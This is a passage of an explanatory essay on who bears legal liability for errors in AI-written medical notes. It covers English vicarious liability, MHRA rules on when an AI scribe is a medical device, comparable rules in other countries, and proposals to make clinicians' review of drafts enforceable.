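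Employers normally pay compensation for their employees' negligence at work, under a rule called vicarious liability. This covers a council's social workers as well as a hospital's doctors. But Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a court first has to find the employee at fault, so the clinician takes the blame even when the hospital pays. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that if nobody can establish who was at fault, the hospital trust or GP practice may still be liable, because it owes patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate.

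NHS Resolution's cover applies even if staff used an AI tool that their employer had not approved, but it does not pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence. Medical Protection, another defence organisation, helps its members with AI claims only if the system is not fully autonomous and a person keeps oversight or makes the final decision. A doctor who accepted every draft into the record without reading it might struggle to show that they had done either.

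### Complaints and lawsuits

Regulators have received few complaints about AI so far. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the General Medical Council closed six at the first stage. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received its first four in 2025 and one more in early 2026, and took one of the five to a full investigation. These complaints concern AI in general, so they don't show how often patients complain about AI-written notes. Many patients with a wrong note would not know AI had written it.

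A lawsuit about an AI scribe may concern the recording, the accuracy of the note, or both. In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient alleges that his doctor's AI scribe recorded him without permission and that the note falsely stated he had agreed to the recording. California law restricts secret recording whether or not it leads to medical harm, so the first allegation does not depend on whether the rest of the note is accurate. A patient who sues for negligence over a wrong dose, however, must show that the error injured them. Disputes over consent may therefore reach the courts sooner, but they provide little evidence of how accurate the notes are.

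### Blame without control

Critics say these rules blame people for systems they do not control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, but this protects the technology and harms the operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generators, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers had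 not provided a direct gauge. A doctor who signs a note after the scribe has deleted the recording also has no direct way to see what went wrong.

Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine. They fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks", absorbing the legal liability for AI they cannot fully understand, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They compare clinicians to the drivers of partly automated cars. They report that in many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to act.

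Overruling the software can be risky too. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, imagines a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may get needless treatment. If the doctor overrules it, they have to justify not taking a biopsy, and the patient may be harmed if the software was right.

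Those medical examples concern software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. A doctor usually has more control over an AI scribe, because a doctor who was in the room can tell that a note is wrong without understanding how the model works. The argument applies better to a summary of a very long record, or to a letter in a language the doctor can't read. It also applies to a doctor who could catch the errors but whose clinic allows only 30 seconds to check each note.

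However, patients benefit when one party answers for everything. Lawton and colleagues explain that it is hard to sue a software company under English product liability law. The patient has to identify and prove the defect, which takes expensive expertise. Software supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and courts judge a product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the employer can afford to pay. If the law divided liability among the doctor, the hospital, the scribe company and the company behind the model, an injured patient might have to pursue all four while each blamed the others.

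The law could be fairer to clinicians without putting patients through that. The hospital could compensate the patient, then recover some of the money from the developer. English law already allows such claims, but a developer may have excluded them in its contract, and the hospital would still have to show that the developer was liable. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* proposes protecting the NHS and clinicians from the cost of claims caused by defective AI without delaying compensation. *Accidental injustice* suggests that developers and clinicians could pool the risk, which could work through insurance. Experts at a Harvard Medical School meeting wanted clinicians to remain legally responsible for care and AI companies to accept part of the liability.

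Some version of this seems better than leaving the whole cost with the hospital. A developer can correct a fault for every user at once, whereas a GP who gets into trouble for missing an error can only be more careful next time.

### When an AI scribe is a medical device

A manufacturer of medical devices has to monitor its products in use and report serious incidents to the UK regulator, the MHRA. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on July 29, explains which AI scribes count as devices in Great Britain. The answer depends on the product's intended purpose, which the regulator judges from the instructions, labels and advertising. These are some of its examples:

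| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to review | No |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments, with a disclaimer | Yes |
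| Saves transcripts without review, then decides which tests are needed and orders them | Yes |

Two scribes that work identically can therefore be regulated differently because of how they are advertised. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects, arguing that a summary which informs a diagnosis is effectively decision support. The Next Web adds that companies have an incentive to market their scribes as passive transcribers. The MHRA has closed one loophole, so a company that promotes a diagnostic feature can't escape regulation with a disclaimer.

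How often an AI scribe makes mistakes does not affect whether it counts as a medical device. A scribe that invents a diagnosis by mistake does not become a device, although the MHRA expects manufacturers to design their products to reduce that risk. A scribe designed to add diagnoses might count as one. Vachhani and colleagues defended writing "likely" peptic ulcer disease in a note when no doctor had named the disease, but the summaries that the MHRA exempts are not meant to go beyond what people discussed. None of the regulator's examples covers a scribe that only writes notes and saves them without review.

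These rules differ from the advice of a year earlier. According to SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, NHS England announced in June 2025 that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I status, the lowest class of medical device. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* traces the uncertainty to an ambiguous February 2025 MHRA document on digital mental health products.

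Few companies seem to have met the 2025 requirement. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports that a November 2025 search found 118 AI scribes on the market. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the researchers could confirm only six of those on the MHRA's register. Under the 2026 guidance, a scribe that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes does not need device status. A GP practice that rejected such a scribe in 2025 because it was not registered could now use it, if the scribe meets the other NHS standards.

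Patients may have lost less protection than this suggests, because companies declare Class I status themselves and only devices in higher classes need certification from an approved outside body. But if a scribe is not a device, its manufacturer also has no legal duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA. Such a duty might have brought cases like the false report of demyelination to the regulator's attention.

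### What English services still have to do

NHS safety standards apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. The supplier has to assess the product's risks, and the service using it has to make its own assessment, keep a log of hazards and plan how to monitor them. SSLMCs says a trained clinical safety officer must oversee this, but that it is unrealistic for every GP practice to appoint one. It wants the NHS to fund a GP to do the job for several practices.

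In the third version of its guidance, NHS England also tells services to ensure that users review and approve the scribe's text before anyone acts on it. Services should monitor accuracy with their own data as well as the manufacturer's. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that suppliers' submissions to its self-certified registry are complete.

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to NHS leaders, makes boards responsible for checking that these arrangements exist. Boards should consider automation bias and make clear who is accountable for reviewing the text. But neither the letter nor the guidance specifies how long a review should take or how a clinician should show that it happened.

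The rules may change again. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up, published its recommendations in September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision and regulators to monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use. Under its proposals, the public could look up safety problems with a particular device.

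HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that contracts should set out which risks the manufacturer and the healthcare provider each control, so that frontline staff do not carry "the full weight" of responsibility. The Commission also wants fines for manufacturers that break the law and a way for patients to get redress after poor care. Many of these proposals concern medical devices, so they would not cover an ordinary AI scribe unless the government changed the definition of a device, which the Commission wants it to consider.

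The Commission recognised the danger of clinicians becoming liability sinks. But Sarah Townley of Medical Protection was disappointed that it made no specific proposals to update product liability law, as quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026) reports that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body began a separate investigation of AI scribes in August 2026 and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. The investigation will study how scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm, and who people think is accountable for their safety. The investigators already say that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to reliably reveal new risks. They are concentrating on adult care in acute hospitals, so the findings may not apply well to general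 practice, where scribes are already common.

### Rules in other countries

Ontario advised doctors to review AI notes but did not enforce an attestation, a formal statement that the signer has checked the text. The province's Auditor General recommended one in the same report that described the drug errors made by approved AI scribes.

In the United States, no federal agency vets ordinary AI scribes before doctors use them. Gerke (2025) explains in *Liability risks of ambient clinical workflows with artificial intelligence* that current transcription tools do not count as regulated medical devices, so others must ensure they are safe. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) finds no national policy for AI that falls outside device regulation. A federal rule proposed in December 2025 would drop a requirement that makers of certified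 record software disclose how some of their AI tools were developed and tested. That requirement was aimed at decision support, so it did not test scribes' notes.

Some states regulate AI messages to patients instead. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires messages written by generative AI about a patient's health to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The rule does not apply if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives clinics a reason to review messages, but patients get no warning even when the review was careless.

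The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stay alert to automation bias. An AI system in healthcare is usually high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification, so a scribe that only drafts notes would probably not be covered. A tool that helps officials assess asylum claims could be covered, but the Act does not govern the Home Office's use of its tool in the UK. The requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as asylum, and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates by up to 16 months.

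Human review can also remove a legal protection. According to NHS England's guidance, people have a right under data protection law not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects. This right may not apply if a clinician formally makes the decision, even if they merely approved what the software wrote.

In New South Wales, Australia, HPCA's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (last updated in October 2025) asks health professionals whether they have checked that the record accurately reflects the consultation. It also reminds them to document the patient's consent to the scribe separately from consent to treatment. Like the English guidance, the advice relies on professionals to check the notes.

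### A duty to review that someone could enforce

In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, quotes their reasons: clinicians lack the time and freedom to question the software, AI can spread existing inequalities on a huge scale, and a single reviewer may not notice harm to people who face several kinds of disadvantage. The article calls for more liability for the organisations that design and use AI, and for communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

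Not all review is "symbolic." Clinicians in California corrected doses and diagnoses in AI drafts, and transcriptionists removed most of the serious errors from dictated notes. But the word fairly describes a rule that a clinician can satisfy by clicking "approve" on an unread note.

To make the duty enforceable, lawmakers would have to place part of it on the service. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. For AI-written records, a regulator could turn these into requirements like the following:

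| What the service provides | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Training on the errors that this scribe tends to make | Ask several signers what those errors are |
| Time for review in the clinic's schedule | Compare the schedule with the record system's logs |
| The recording or transcript, until the review period ends | Pick recent notes and ask to see their sources |
| The right to reject a draft or stop using the scribe | Follow up what happened after staff complained |
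| An attestation that states what the signer checked the note against | Compare a sample of signed notes with their sources |

An attestation would achieve little without the other requirements. Doctors could click a second box as automatically as the first, and having attested to a check they didn't do might make it easier to blame them later. The attestation would be more useful if it recorded a fact someone could test, such as "checked against the transcript" or "checked from memory on the same day".

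The requirements would also help to divide the blame. A clinic that booked patients too tightly for anyone to read the notes would answer for a missed error. If the clinic provided the time and the transcript but the doctor did not look, the doctor would have a much weaker excuse. The service and the supplier would answer for an error that a careful reader could not reasonably have caught.

A service would need good records to settle such cases. NHS Resolution advises NHS bodies to record which AI tools and versions they used and how clinicians considered the output. A hospital would also need to keep the scribe's original draft for a time, because it could not tell from the final note alone whether the scribe or the doctor introduced an error.

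In England, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care services, could do some of this checking. According to NHS England's guidance, the commission's inspectors may already look at staff training and incident reporting where services use new technology. They would need the power to penalise a service for inadequate review before a patient is harmed, because a negligence claim can only follow an injury.

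This duty would not address the *Lancet* article's concern about inequality, because a doctor who reads one note at a time can't see that a scribe makes more mistakes with patients who have a particular accent. The service would have to compare error rates across groups of patients, and someone would need the authority to withdraw the scribe if it made many more mistakes with one group.

It could also be unworkable where clinicians are scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that clinicians in many poorer countries see extremely large numbers of patients, so it may be unrealistic to assume someone is always free to check. In a clinic with one doctor and a hundred patients a day, the doctor would probably falsely attest to having checked the notes, or go back to keeping almost none. A better rule for that clinic might require the doctor to check only the allergies, medicines and diagnoses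 in every note, and someone else to audit a sample of the rest.
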